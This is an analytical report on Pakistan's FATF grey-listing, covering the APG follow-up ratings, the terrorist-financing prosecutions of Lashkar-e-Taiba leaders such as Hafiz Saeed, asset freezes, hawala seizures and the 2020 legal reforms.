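In the first round, Pakistan asked for three upgrades and got one, for the Financial Monitoring Unit, after changing the law so that the unit could send information directly to the counter-terrorism police. The APG refused an upgrade on risk because the new rules for estate agents, the post office and the savings scheme carried no penalties. Pakistan disputed the whole process for the Recommendation on asset freezes, which covers Resolution 1267, and the reviewers left that rating for the next APG plenary to settle.

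Pakistan requested 23 upgrades in the second round, and Aaj News' *Pakistan gets an approving nod from APG on FATF action plan* reported that 20 of them became passes. The review covered evidence up to 1 October 2020. Parliament had amended about 15 laws that summer, so the reviewers were often grading rules that were only weeks old. In September 2020, Pakistan had brought the savings scheme under the money-laundering law, given it a supervisory board and set penalties. The APG found it unclear how far anyone was supervising the scheme in practice, and judged supervision of estate agents, jewellers and accountants to be at an early stage. It still gave Pakistan a pass on risk, because the main test is whether an enforceable rule exists.

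Pakistan's rating for asset freezes also rose to largely compliant in this round. Pakistan showed that it typically turned a change in the UN list into a binding domestic order, then published and circulated it by the following day, including on weekends and holidays. This was an improvement on 2018. Banks now learn quickly who is on the list, but that does not by itself uncover property that a listed person holds in a relative's name.

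Reviewers cut Pakistan's grade for legal assistance to foreign countries from partially compliant to non-compliant after Parliament passed a law on the subject. The APG welcomed the law in principle, but it required the authorities to notify the person concerned before they approved a foreign request, which would have given a suspect time to move the money. Parliament removed that requirement in July 2021, and the grade rose to largely compliant in the last round.

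This episode is the best evidence that the reviewers were reading the laws closely. They also had little reason to be lenient. The second-round team included experts from Canada, New Zealand, Spain and France, and France had co-sponsored the original listing. APG members, including India, adopted the report without objection. Experts from China and Hong Kong handled the last round with the APG's secretariat, so a sceptic could suspect favouritism there, but that round added only three of the 28 new passes.

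The third round raised the total to 35, according to Dawn's *Pakistan’s FATF panel ranking gets better* (2021). FATF's *Pakistan's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021) lists the four upgrades, including those for customer checks and bank supervision.

The last round shows that a passing grade can rest on little enforcement. The APG's *4th Follow-Up Report Mutual Evaluation of Pakistan* (2022) raised the rating for supervision of non-financial professions to largely compliant. The tax authority had made 467 full inspections and 412 narrower ones of estate agents, jewellers and similar businesses, and had issued fines and warnings. Supervision of lawyers had hardly begun. Pakistan had confirmed that 130 of its nearly 187,000 registered lawyers offered services covered by the rules, and it was still surveying most of the profession. The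 reviewers judged the remaining deficiencies minor.

That left two Recommendations short of a pass, one on new technologies, including virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and one on freezing and confiscating assets for foreign governments. For the latter, Pakistani law still required notice to the owner in some cases before a court could act. In *Pakistan's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022), the FATF confirmed the total of 38 and kept Pakistan in enhanced follow-up. The APG had moved it to this middle category after the second round.

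### Two figures from different years

In September 2022, before the plenary that took Pakistan off the grey list, Dawn reported that the APG had rated the country's effectiveness "low" on 10 of 11 outcomes. The newspaper treated this as a new finding from an APG update dated 2 September, and concluded that Pakistan had made major progress on technical compliance but was still far behind on effectiveness.

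The APG had reissued its table of ratings without re-examining effectiveness, so the effectiveness column still held the grades from the October 2018 visit. In the first follow-up report the APG said it would look at effectiveness in "a later follow-up assessment", which could lead to new grades. The reviewers in the second and fourth rounds again said they had not analysed it, and the third round changed only technical grades. When Pakistan left the list in October 2022, the ten "low" grades were four years old.

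The timing of the ratings weakens the charge that Pakistan wrote laws for show. Critics point out that Pakistan was rated compliant or largely compliant on 38 of 40 FATF recommendations but low on 10 of 11 measures of effectiveness. But the low ratings date from 2018 and most of the laws from 2020, so the ratings could not reflect how Pakistan enforced those laws.

The 38 passes measure laws, regulations and formal powers, as the reviewers said each time. They are good evidence against the charge that Pakistan did nothing, but very weak evidence that LeT found it harder to raise money.

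The action plan was the only official test of practice after 2018. Most of its items required Pakistan to demonstrate results, and Dawn reported that a joint FATF and APG team of 15 checked them on site from 29 August to 2 September 2022. Several items overlapped with outcomes 9 and 10, so a retest in late 2022 would probably have raised at least those two grades from "low", though quite possibly only to "moderate", which still means that the system needs major improvements. There is no good basis for guessing the grade for an outcome the plans hardly touched, such as blocking money for weapons programmes.

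### Who calls the reform cosmetic, and who denies it

In 2021, after the second round, Pakistan's finance ministry called the results a "manifestation of the irreversibility and sustainability" of the whole process, according to The Express Tribune's *FATF APG clears Pakistan on 22 more points*. The ministry added that the technical upgrades would help Pakistan achieve the 11 outcomes.

The argument that legal reform can improve outcomes is reasonable, and the Financial Monitoring Unit is the best example. However willing officials were, the law kept the unit's information from reaching the counter-terrorism police in time, and changing the law removed that obstacle. But better laws only make better enforcement possible and do not produce it by themselves. In the 2018 grades, Pakistan's terrorist-financing offence was already largely compliant, yet the results were low.

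"Irreversibility" is harder to defend, because Pakistan left the list in 2015 with a legal framework that satisfied the FATF and was back on it in 2018. The laws will probably last, since repealing them takes a public vote that other governments would notice. But enforcement can weaken without changing any of the 38 grades, for example if a police unit opens fewer cases or a prosecutor lets an appeal go unopposed.

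Indian officials have been the most persistent critics of Pakistan's reforms, from the arrests of 2019 to the plenary of October 2026. India has an obvious interest in whether the reforms are judged cosmetic, which is a reason to check its claims against other evidence but does not make them false. Its best evidence is about particular men and groups, which the APG's grades do not cover.

In July 2026, a comment from Pakistan, *Why Pakistan Does Not Belong on the FATF Grey List* (Bangash, 2026), predicted that India would bring video clips and a dossier to the October meeting to portray Pakistan as still financing militancy, and argued against putting the country back on the list. The technical grades support part of that case. Pakistan has 38 passes, including all six core Recommendations, so it is far from the listing thresholds for technical compliance. But good grades would not protect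 it from another nomination like the one in 2018.

Ahmed (2026), in *India's FATF play and Pakistan's institutional answer*, also sees a political motive behind India's campaign but recommends that Pakistan respond with better documentation and cleaner institutions. For Ahmed, leaving the list did not settle the matter. Better documentation is not proof of sincere reform, because an honest police force needs good records to prove its work to outsiders, but a state that cared only about the assessors would improve its records too. Pakistan's record-keeping has improved. The APG rated its statistics fully compliant in 2022, after the national counter-terrorism authority had built a database of terrorist-financing investigations, prosecutions and convictions.

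Haq (2026) argues in *Expanding AML powers*, an article about plans to widen the authorities' powers, that effectiveness will depend less on larger statutory powers than on the competence and accountability of the institutions that hold them. Applied to 2018–2022, this suggests that the reforms went furthest where the problem was smallest. It also suggests an explanation that both camps tend to overlook, which is that investigators may have been overworked or badly trained. A state with such investigators could have good laws and a "low" on outcome 9, but so could a state that protects LeT. The order in which Pakistan completed its action plan, with cases against the groups' leaders last, is better evidence of reluctance than any of the APG's ratings.

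The ratings support the fairly limited judgement that Pakistan rebuilt its legal framework, mostly within about a year. Reviewers from countries with no wish to flatter Pakistan confirmed the work. The next full evaluation will need to assess whether the state uses that framework against the groups it was once accused of protecting.

### The next evaluation

Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency has been preparing for that evaluation since at least June 2026, when Dunya News' *FIA to establish FATF desks across country to track implementation of* reported that the agency would open FATF desks nationwide to collect data. In August, SAMAA TV's *Pakistan begins preparations for FATF 2027 report* described a three-member desk in Karachi compiling performance figures. Ten specialised units were working across the country, including one for seizures and one for virtual assets.

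The date is less clear than that headline suggests. SAMAA TV refers to a 2027 report and an upcoming assessment, but the FATF's calendar, on the page *Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG)*, lists "possible" dates of November 2029 for the visit to Pakistan and July 2030 for the plenary discussion. The 2027 report may be an interim document, or the Pakistani agencies may be working to an older timetable. The FATF's calendar is the better guide because the FATF and the APG will schedule the visit. If the visit takes place in November 2029, the "low" grades of October 2018 will have stood for more than 11 years before assessors review them.

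The assessors will grade laws and effectiveness again, using a methodology the FATF adopted in 2022 to give results more weight. For outcome 9, they will examine whether investigations and convictions match the risk that Pakistan itself now rates as high, and whether this work continued after the grey-listing ended. For outcome 10, they will examine whether the authorities find and freeze the property of listed people, and whether they can tell an ordinary charity from a militant front like FIF. The desks' figures will be important evidence.

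Poor effectiveness ratings could by themselves put Pakistan back under review. If the old thresholds still apply, it can no longer rely on its 38 passes on technical compliance and must also clear both effectiveness thresholds. It started with ten outcomes rated "low" and one "moderate". It could clear the thresholds by raising nine outcomes to "moderate", or by raising three to "substantial" while leaving no more than five at "low". Either would be a large change from 2018.

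A visit in 2029 would come seven years after the grey-list pressure ended, so it would be a good test of whether the reforms lasted but a much poorer guide to how Pakistan was treating the groups in 2022. Another "low" on outcome 10 could mean that the crackdown was never real, or that it was real and the state later let it lapse.

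## Court cases against Lashkar-e-Taiba's leaders

Between February 2020 and May 2022, anti-terrorism courts in Pakistan convicted most of Lashkar-e-Taiba's best-known leaders, almost always for financing terrorism. The APG's passing grades were for the laws Pakistan wrote, while these cases show how its police, prosecutors and judges applied them. The FATF waited longest for this kind of enforcement, since the last open item of the 2018 plan concerned senior leaders of UN-listed groups.

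### Arrests and releases before 2019

Pakistan detained Hafiz Saeed repeatedly before 2019, but no court convicted him. The authorities detained him in December 2001, eight days after the attack on India's parliament, released him at the end of March 2002 and detained him again in May. In August 2006, after the bombing of Mumbai's commuter trains, the Punjab government put him under house arrest. The Lahore High Court freed him on 28 August, the government detained him again the same day, and the court freed him again in October. The authorities put him back under house arrest in December 2008, when the UN added him to its sanctions list after the Mumbai attacks, and the High Court freed him in June 2009.

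Most of this was preventive detention, which lets the authorities hold someone they think likely to cause disorder without charging a crime. It can be imposed quickly but lapses unless a court or review board agrees to extend it. In September 2009 the state tried criminal charges instead, over speeches in Faisalabad in which Saeed had allegedly praised jihad and asked for money for his preaching organisation, JuD. Two High Court judges threw the charges out that October for lack of evidence, as the legal news service JURIST reported in *Pakistan court drops charges against leader of group* (2009). The judges also held that JuD was not banned in Pakistan, so raising money for it was not an offence. Saeed then moved about freely until January 2017, when the government put him under house arrest for another ten months.

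Earlier arrests had ended in release, so observers had good reason to expect the same after the 2019 arrest. It is less clear whether the government wanted the earlier cases to fail. Judges ordered the releases, and they had a legal point. But the 2009 case failed because JuD was not banned, and the government could have banned it at any time. It began to do so only with an ordinance in February 2018, and formally banned JuD and its charity, FIF, in March 2019.

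### Saeed's convictions

On 3 July 2019 the Punjab police's Counter Terrorism Department registered 23 cases against JuD's leaders. Officers arrested Saeed two weeks later. An anti-terrorism court indicted him in December and convicted him in two cases on 12 February 2020. According to JURIST's *Pakistan anti-terrorism court convicts Hafiz Saeed in two terror-financing cases* (2020), prosecutors accused him of collecting money in several cities of Punjab through assets he held ostensibly for charity. His associate Malik Zafar Iqbal, the secretary of the Al-Anfaal Trust, received the same sentence.

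Each case had two counts. One was membership of a banned organisation, which carries a maximum of six months, according to Newsweek Pakistan. The other was terrorist financing, which brought five years. Under the section of the Anti-Terrorism Act that prosecutors generally used, it is enough to knowingly receive or provide money or property for the benefit of a banned organisation, even if it does not pay for an attack. The prosecution therefore had to link a person to a building, a plot of land or a vehicle, and link that property to the banned group, but did not have to say how the group had used it.

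None of Saeed's convictions is for violence or concerns the Mumbai attacks. One reason is practical, since title deeds, trust registers and donation records are in Pakistani government offices, whereas much of the evidence about the attacks is in India. The FATF had also asked about financing. A less flattering reason is that a financing trial can avoid the question of who trained and equipped the gunmen, which a murder trial could hardly have avoided if the critics are right about the army's role. The verdicts are consistent with either explanation, and both probably played a part.

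The defendants argued that they had left LeT before Pakistan banned it in January 2002, and that the state had built its cases on a link to a defunct trust that existed to construct mosques. *Hafiz Saeed jailed for 11 years*, in The News, reported this argument along with the sentence. The Daily Times headline that day was *Hafiz Saeed behind bars for five and a half years*. Both headlines were correct because the judge had imposed five and a half years in each of two cases and ordered the terms to run concurrently. Saeed's lawyer told the Daily Times that the sentences totalled 11 years but that Saeed would serve half that.

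The gap between the two kinds of number grew with each verdict.

| Date of verdict | Cases | Reported term | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2020 | 2 | 5½ years in each | 11 |
| 19 November 2020 | 1 | 5½ years (Dawn) or 10½ years (his lawyer) | 16½ or 21½ |
| 24 December 2020 | 1 | 15½ years | 32 or 37 |
| 7 April 2022 | 2 | 31 years for both | 63 or 68 |

Dawn's *Hafiz Saeed convicted in another terror financing case* (2020) reported that Saeed would serve no extra time for the November verdict. In April 2022 the judge ordered the new sentences to run concurrently with each other and with any he had already received, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj English TV. According to JURIST's *Pakistan court sentences Islamist terrorist Hafiz Saeed to 31 years imprisonment* (2022), it was unclear how much longer he would spend in jail as a result.

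Accounts of Saeed often give his total sentence as 42 years, which adds the 11 years of February 2020 to the 31 of April 2022 but leaves out the two verdicts in between. *Hafiz Muhammad Saeed*, the UN Security Council's summary of the reasons for his place on its sanctions list, describes him as serving 78 years for seven cases since 12 February 2020. The press reports cover six cases and at most 68 years. A seventh case that drew 10 or 15 years would account for the difference, but it is equally possible that officials and reporters counted differently.

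The time Saeed serves depends on his longest single term. If the 31 years were split about evenly between the two cases, no term is longer than roughly 15 or 16 years, and the last would end around 2036 or 2037, before any remission or credit for time in custody. He was born in June 1950, so he would then be in his late eighties. That is a long sentence for a man of his age, but far shorter than 78 years. The fines were small, at 15,000 rupees (about $100) each in the first two cases.

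The first verdict against Saeed was evidence of Pakistan's commitment to prosecuting terrorists in a way that his earlier detentions were not, though the Express Tribune editorial *Hafiz Saeed's sentence* (2020) overstates it in calling the verdict "heartening proof". For 18 years the state had detained Saeed under orders that lapsed. Now it had a conviction that only a higher court could overturn. It then pursued further convictions it did not need, since they added little beyond longer sentences. Given Saeed's following in Punjab, a government merely indifferent to him would not have prosecuted him. The government may still have risked less than it appears, because LeT's leaders responded to the charges with lawyers.

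### The acquittal of October 2021

The most informative court record comes from a case the state lost. On 3 April 2021 an anti-terrorism court in Lahore convicted six JuD men over four ambulances belonging to the Al-Anfaal Trust. JURIST's *Pakistan anti-terrorism court sentences 5 for terror financing* (2021) reported that five of them got nine years each. The sixth, Saeed's brother-in-law and deputy Abdul Rehman Makki, got six months. On 12 October the Lahore High Court acquitted all six. Its judgment, published in a Pakistani law report as *Malik Zafar Iqbal etc. versus State etc* (2023), sets out the prosecution's case step by step.

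The case began on 10 November 2020, when a police inspector in Lahore received a tip that the trust was a front for LeT and had bought the ambulances as cover for raising money. Little seems to have happened for the next four months. On 27 March 2021 investigators questioned three of the accused, who were already in jail in other cases. The three said that three other men had managed the funds, and police arrested those men on 29 March. On 1 April the court charged all six. The same day, the prosecution asked to add its main witness, whom it had left off its list, gave the defence a copy of his statement and put him on the stand. Two days later the judge convicted all six. The three new defendants received nine-year sentences five days after their arrest.

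The Anti-Terrorism Act requires its special courts to sit from day to day and decide within seven days, so speed alone doesn't show that a trial was a sham. But the High Court found most of the case unsound. The charge alleged that the men had been collecting money for the ambulances at about 11 a.m. on 10 November 2020, but two of them were in custody that day. The trust had bought the ambulances in 2010 and 2011, long before the government banned it in May 2019, and Pakistan's constitution forbids punishing anyone for an act that was lawful at the time. Whoever drafted the charge seems to have mistaken the date of the tip-off for the date of the alleged crime.

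The witness, a dealer in motorcycles and property, testified that a few years earlier he had seen three of the accused hand over money for the ambulances. He could not give the date, place or amount, and the judges concluded that he had assumed from the government's ban on the trust that the money went to terrorism. They described him as "squishy about almost everything". Near the end of the hearing, the prosecutor conceded that the charge did not match the police report and asked for a retrial. The judges refused because they thought the prosecution had "no case at all".

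The acquittals can be read in Pakistan's favour, since a provincial high court cleared six leaders of a UN-listed group while the FATF was still waiting for results against senior leaders. The judges were plainly not convicting to order. Defence counsel had argued that the government banned the trust under pressure from international agencies. The case reflects much worse on the police and the trial court. They quickly produced a conviction, at a time when Pakistan needed convictions, on a charge that would not have survived a careful reading. An action plan that rewards convictions will lead to some that are as poorly founded as this one.

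The High Court's acquittal of six JuD leaders probably freed few of them. The court ordered their release only if no other case required their detention, and Dawn's *Six JuD leaders acquitted in terror financing case* (2021) reported as many as 41 police cases against JuD leaders. *Court convicts three JuD leaders* reported that Iqbal and JuD's spokesman, Yahya Mujahid, had also received 14 and a half years each in two other cases.

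The ambulance case raises a doubt about the other convictions. Defence lawyers said that Saeed's first convictions also rested on the Al-Anfaal Trust, so he too could argue that the property predated the ban on the trust. But LeT itself has been banned since January 2002, and the later ban does not matter if the prosecution can show that the money was for LeT and the trust was only the vehicle. The prosecution tried that argument in the ambulance case and could not prove it. Saeed has since asked the High Court to overturn his convictions, and a court official said that two judges would hear the case on a date still to be fixed (Outlook India, *26/11 Accused Hafiz Saeed Challenges Terror Financing Convictions In Lahore High Court*).

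### Lakhvi, Mir, Makki and Bhuttavi

India and the United States regard Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi as LeT's operations chief at the time of the Mumbai attacks. JURIST's *Pakistan anti-terrorism court sentences terrorist leader to five years in prison* (2021) reported that police arrested him on 2 January 2021 for using a dispensary to collect and distribute money for terrorism. The court sentenced him on 8 January to five years in prison. If the term began then and no other court has added to it, it would have ended by January 2026, and Pakistan would no longer have a conviction on which to hold him.

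American prosecutors charged Sajid Mir in 2011 with directing the Mumbai gunmen by telephone, and the FBI offered a $5 million reward for him. Pakistani officials had told foreign governments that he was dead, but after those governments asked for proof, he turned out to be alive and within reach of the police. An anti-terrorism court sentenced him in May 2022 to about 15 years, again for terrorist financing. The Counter Terrorism Department usually publicised its convictions but did not announce this one. The news came out only in late June, around the time the FATF accepted that Pakistan was pursuing senior leaders.

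The prosecution was therefore real in the sense that a court imposed a long sentence on a man whom the state had earlier hidden or at best failed to look for. The claim that he was dead is hard to explain innocently. The episode also makes all the government's other statements about these men's whereabouts less credible.

Makki received the lightest sentences. Besides the six months in the ambulance case, he got six months in one of the cases in which Iqbal and Mujahid got 14 and a half years. The News reported that the High Court suspended another one-year sentence against him and Abdus Salam, presumably Abdul Salam Bhuttavi, while it considered their appeals. The UN added Makki to its sanctions list in January 2023, three months after Pakistan left the grey list. His entry lists him as LeT's deputy chief, with an address at the group's headquarters complex at Muridke, near Lahore. Addresses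 in sanctions entries can be years out of date, but this one is surprising for a man whom several courts had convicted of belonging to the organisation.

Makki died in December 2024. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) records that the committee removed him and Bhuttavi from its sanctions list in May 2026.

Bhuttavi, a founding member who twice ran LeT in Saeed's absence, died in a prison in Punjab in May 2023 while serving a sentence for terrorist financing, according to Firstpost's *26/11 mastermind Hafiz Saeed in Pakistan govt custody*. Pakistan had left the list seven months earlier, so at least one senior leader was in prison after the pressure of the listing had ended. His death there is better evidence of real custody than any official statement about the others.

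### The Mumbai trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has brought only one prosecution of LeT leaders for the 2008 killings themselves. In November 2009 an anti-terrorism court charged Lakhvi and six other men, but not Saeed, with planning and supporting the attacks. The court granted Lakhvi bail in December 2014, and he left prison the following April. When Pakistan came off the grey list, almost 13 years after the trial began, the court had still not reached a verdict.

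Pakistan's prosecutors say the case cannot go on unless Indian witnesses testify in Pakistan. India says it has handed over ample evidence and that Pakistan lacks the will to use it. There is some evidence for both positions. A Pakistani judicial commission went to Mumbai in 2012 to take evidence, but the terms of the visit did not let it cross-examine anyone, and the court in Pakistan rejected the results. A second commission cross-examined witnesses in 2013, but the court still reached no verdict. In May 2013, gunmen in Islamabad killed the lead prosecutor, Chaudhry Zulfiqar Ali. He was also prosecuting the murder of former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, so the motive is uncertain, but the killing can only have made the job less attractive to others.

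Pakistan took six days to convict Lakhvi in a financing case over a dispensary but could not finish trying him for the 166 deaths in the Mumbai attacks. Evidence of murder across a hostile border is much harder to gather than evidence about a clinic in Punjab, which explains a good part of the difference but hardly explains 13 years without a verdict. The FATF's plan did not require Pakistan to finish the Mumbai trial, because that case concerns murder, not financing, and the trial did not advance while Pakistan was on the grey list.

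Mathrubhumi's *Face the law* (August 2026) reported that an Indian court had formally proclaimed Saeed, Lakhvi, Mir and three others absconders in the Mumbai case, a step towards trying them in their absence. Pakistan will not extradite them. When India asked for Saeed in a money-laundering case in December 2023, the Foreign Office replied that the two countries had no extradition treaty, according to The Standard's *Pakistan Rejects India Demand for Hafiz Saeed*. Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, by then a former foreign minister, said in July 2025 that Pakistan could hand over "individuals of concern" if India cooperated in return.

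### Saeed in 2026

Pakistan says Saeed has been in custody since July 2019, in Lahore's Kot Lakhpat jail. The UN's summary also lists him as in custody, but the committee that maintains the list relies on information from governments, in this case presumably Pakistan's. In July 2026, Daily Pakistan's *India names Hafiz Saeed as Pahalgam 'Mastermind' despite his imprisonment since 2020* (2026) still described him as jailed, so his appeal had not freed him by then.

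Doubts that Hafiz Saeed is really in jail go back to at least June 2021, when a bomb near his house in Lahore killed three people and some accounts placed him at home. Outlook India mentioned unconfirmed reports that he was living in a protected location instead of the jail. Pakistan has detained him outside jail before, in a government rest house in 2006. No independent body has published a check on where he is being held.

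In September 2026, Indian investigators told a court in Jammu that Saeed was in Pakistan, "deliberately evading his arrest", and supplying militants in Kashmir with weapons, money and instructions, according to The Pioneer's *Hafiz Saeed in Pakistan, Jammu court issues second NBW in two months* (2026). (An NBW is a non-bailable warrant.) The claim that he is evading arrest is little evidence that he is free, because Indian procedure treats anyone abroad who does not answer an Indian warrant as an absconder, even a prisoner in Lahore. The claim that he is giving orders is more serious, but the investigators attributed it to information from arrested militants that had not yet been tested at trial.

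On balance Saeed is probably still in some form of state custody, and nobody outside the Pakistani government can say how strict it is.

It is hard to judge LeT's strength from Hafiz Saeed's imprisonment. In July 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged him over the shooting of 25 tourists and a local man at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April 2025. *NIA names LeT chief Hafiz Saeed as accused in Pahalgam terror attack* (The Week, 2026) reported that the agency charged him both personally and as head of LeT and of The Resistance Front, which it calls LeT's proxy. Pakistan denies any part in the attack. If the agency is right about Saeed, nearly six years in custody had not stopped him from running operations. If it is right about the group but wrong about him, LeT could mount a major attack while its founder was in prison. LeT could have been crippled only if it was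 not involved, and even then the Lahore court records would not show it, because no judge there had to ask how much money or how many recruits the group still had.

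## Seized assets, new laws and other official counts

Pakistan tried LeT's leaders a few at a time, but its government also reported action on a far larger scale against seminaries, ambulances, bank accounts and money brokers. The government supplied nearly all the figures. Most of them count official actions, such as taking over a school, and don't show who was running the school a year later.

### The ordinance of 2018 and the order of 2019

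Until 2018 Pakistan's own list of banned groups did not match the UN's, which had helped defeat the 2009 charges against Saeed. The president closed this gap on 9 February 2018, while parliament was not in session, by issuing the *Anti-Terrorism (Amendment) Ordinance, 2018*. Its one new clause made any group on the UN list a banned group under the Anti-Terrorism Act as well. Dawn expected the main effect to be a ban on JuD, FIF and two other UN-listed trusts, Al Akhtar and Al Rashid.

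An ordinance lapses after 120 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and in October 2018 Saeed's lawyers told a court in Islamabad that this one had expired. The government had made the change just over a week before the FATF met, then let it lapse once Pakistan was on the grey list anyway. In March 2019 it had to ban JuD and FIF again.

The second measure, which lasted, was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *United Nations Security Council (Freezing and Seizure) Order, 2019*. The government issued it on 4 March 2019, ten days after the FATF had publicly named the groups that worried it. According to the APG's second follow-up report, earlier orders had told "all concerned" to act but had not defined the phrase. The new order bound any person, company or office in control of a listed group's property, whether or not they had a legal right to it. They had to freeze the property without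 delay, report to the ministry within 48 hours and look after it until the ministry decided what to do with it. The duty covered land, buildings, cash and shares, any income from them, and property that other people held on a listed person's behalf.

In a *Message from the Foreign Minister* (2019), the ministry explained that the provincial governments in particular had needed more detailed rules. This is plausible, since provincial officials would have to take over most of the buildings. The State Bank of Pakistan, the central bank, told banks about the order in its *Guidelines on Compliance of Government of Pakistan's Notifications* (2019). That circular is dated 31 May, almost three months after the order, although banks already had older instructions on UN sanctions.

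### Where a freeze leaks

To freeze a charity's assets, the government publishes its name, and banks then search their customers, block any matching accounts and report them. Officials take over the charity's buildings and vehicles. The charity can no longer pay its staff, and anyone who knowingly gives it money commits a crime. The armed group behind it loses whatever share of the donations it was taking, along with the classrooms and clinics where it won sympathisers and found recruits.

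Seizing JuD's assets harms LeT's fighters indirectly, and the extent of the harm depends on how much the charity was subsidising them. JuD's clinics also cost money to run, so if somebody else starts paying the doctors, LeT can save that expense and keep much of the goodwill.

Cash donations are the simplest way around a blocked bank account. *To avoid global watchlist, Pakistan takes control of Islamist charities*, a Reuters report published in The Christian Science Monitor, describes visits to three JuD sites within days of the takeover that the government announced on 14 February 2018. At a seminary near Rawalpindi, where the government had appointed one caretaker, a teacher told the journalists that "people come and donate". At a mosque under construction in Rawalpindi, banners appealed for money for Muslims in Kashmir, Palestine and Syria.

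Six months later the government had frozen the accounts of JuD and FIF but had still released no money for the institutions it seized. A senior official told Dawn that charity was covering their expenses as usual, because that summer's caretaker government had no authority to make policy. Dawn reported that a survey by Punjab's religious endowments department put their running costs at about 24.6 million rupees a year, or roughly $200,000. Reuters estimated that the seminary near Rawalpindi, with some 160 students, cost 12 to 18 million rupees a year by itself, so the survey can have covered only a handful of places. The province could easily have paid for them, but it left donors to do so, as they had before.

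Property is harder to act against when it is held under a new name or by friendly trustees. The 2019 order covers property that a listed group controls "directly or indirectly", but officials must notice the connection and prove it. The Lahore High Court threw out the ambulance case partly for lack of such proof.

The state can also keep a front going. JuD's headquarters at Muridke, a 200-acre campus with schools, a hospital, rice fields and a stud farm, officially came under government control at the end of 2008, after the UN listing. The Express Tribune's *Punjab govt funds institutes linked to Jamaat-ud-Dawa* (2010) reported that the province had given 79.7 million rupees to institutions on the campus. The province budgeted another 61.35 million for the campus administrator in the financial year 2013–14, according to Firstpost. The provincial government defended itself by saying that its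 administrator kept JuD from operating while local people kept their clinic and schools.

The defence has some force, since closing a district's only hospital harms its patients. But JuD was still running the Muridke campus when Reuters visited in February 2018, more than nine years after the first takeover. A JuD official there said the government had just added an administrator, two school principals and a doctor, and had sent five policemen to join about 100 JuD guards. It had also renamed the campus the Government Health and Education Complex Sheikhupura.

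Conditions may have improved after that, since the FATF accepted the plan's item on the groups' facilities in October 2020. But the UN still listed Muridke as Makki's address in 2023.

### Seminaries, accounts and money brokers

The best-known figures come from the crackdown of March 2019, after the Pulwama bombing. The interior ministry announced that the provinces had taken over 182 seminaries, 34 schools or colleges, 163 dispensaries, 184 ambulances, five hospitals and eight offices, and had put 121 people in preventive detention (Arab News, *Pakistan says it has taken control of 182 religious schools in crackdown*). Newspapers in several countries printed these numbers, but all got them from the ministry.

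The ministry's total of 182 seminaries covered all the banned groups together. The Hans India's *121 detained in crackdown on banned groups, 182 madrasas* (2019) put the number of JuD's seminaries alone at about 300. Even if all 182 had belonged to JuD, which they did not, more than a hundred of its seminaries would have been left. The total may also include sites that provinces had already taken over in 2018. The state announced a takeover at Muridke in 2008 and another in 2018, so a count of takeovers is weak evidence of control. Saudi Gazette noted at the time that previous large crackdowns on anti-India groups had been broadly cosmetic.

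In spring 2020, the website of Pakistan's National Counter Terrorism Authority put the total frozen at more than 200 million rupees, then about $1.2 million. That covered everyone on the national list, not just JuD, and by Reuters' estimate of costs would have run 11 to 17 seminaries for a year. The small sum does not prove that banks were careless, because the UN had listed JuD in December 2008 and its treasurers had a decade to empty their accounts. Even a freeze that finds little money makes it harder to use banks in future.

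Officials seized far more from hawala brokers. Pakistan told the APG that between October 2018 and December 2020 it opened 504 cases against illegal money-transfer businesses, arrested 827 people and seized 2,671 million rupees ($16.8 million). It also raised the maximum prison term to five years, made the offence non-bailable and limited trials to six months. The APG concluded that the penalties now deterred people, and raised Pakistan's grade for this Recommendation to fully compliant.

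The campaign against hawala brokers was probably real, because seized cash and arrested brokers are harder to invent than a transfer of management. Its effect on LeT is unclear. Most hawala customers are ordinary families, many of them receiving wages from relatives abroad, and the figures do not separate their money from militants' money. The average seizure was about 5.3 million rupees ($33,000) per case, which suggests many small brokers. There was one conviction for every five cases, 101 in total, though some of the later cases must still have been in court.

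### The laws of 2020

Parliament passed most of the new laws between July and September 2020. The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, counts more than ten amended laws over the whole listing in its *Country briefing*, while Dawn gives a figure of about 15 for that summer alone. The two probably used different counting methods, since parliament amended the Anti-Terrorism Act more than once.

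One of the bills in the package was the National Assembly's *Anti-terrorism (Amendment) Act, 2020*. As introduced, it required banks to freeze a banned person's money without notice, barred them from giving that person a loan or a credit card, and cancelled the person's gun licences. It extended the ban on funding to organisations that a banned person owned or controlled. Companies that broke the rules faced fines of up to 50 million rupees, and guilty directors and employees faced five to ten years in prison. Anyone who defied the orders implementing UN sanctions could go to prison for up to ten years, whereas previously the government had relied mainly on a fine of 10 million rupees, about $65,000.

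The bill also shifted power from judges to the police. Investigators had needed an anti-terrorism court's permission to demand a customer's records from a bank, but under the bill they needed only the permission of a deputy inspector general of police or an officer of similar rank. The change speeds up the kind of inquiry that had stalled before 2018, but it also means police can seek a political opponent's bank records without justifying the request to a court. A later amendment let investigators, with a court's approval, run undercover operations, intercept communications and enter computer systems for 60 days.

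Another amendment, to the UN Security Council Act, protects anyone who freezes property in good faith from being sued or prosecuted. Banks wanted that protection, since a bank that can be sued for a mistaken freeze will hesitate to freeze accounts. Pakistan has published a procedure for releasing money frozen by mistake, for example when a customer shares a name with a militant, but the customer cannot claim damages from a bank that acted in good faith.

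The opposition, which had a majority in the Senate, voted down two of the bills in August 2020, one on money laundering and one on religious endowments in Islamabad. The government passed them at a joint sitting of both houses on 16 September, and opposition members walked out. They accused ministers of using the FATF's deadline to take powers that the FATF had never requested. Ministers replied that the opposition was blocking the bills to get softer anti-corruption laws. The deadline shortened the debate and left parliament little time to work out which provisions the FATF required and which only the government wanted.

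### The names that came off the watch list

Pakistan also keeps a national list of banned individuals, which banks use to screen customers. It had about 7,600 names in October 2018. In April 2020 Castellum.AI, which sells software for checking such lists, reported in *Pakistan Removes Almost 4,000 From Terrorist Watchlist, Possibly Including Terrorist Leaders* (2020) that about 3,800 of those names had been removed. About 1,800 of them were removed in the roughly five weeks after the company began tracking the list on 9 March. The government had not announced any of the removals.

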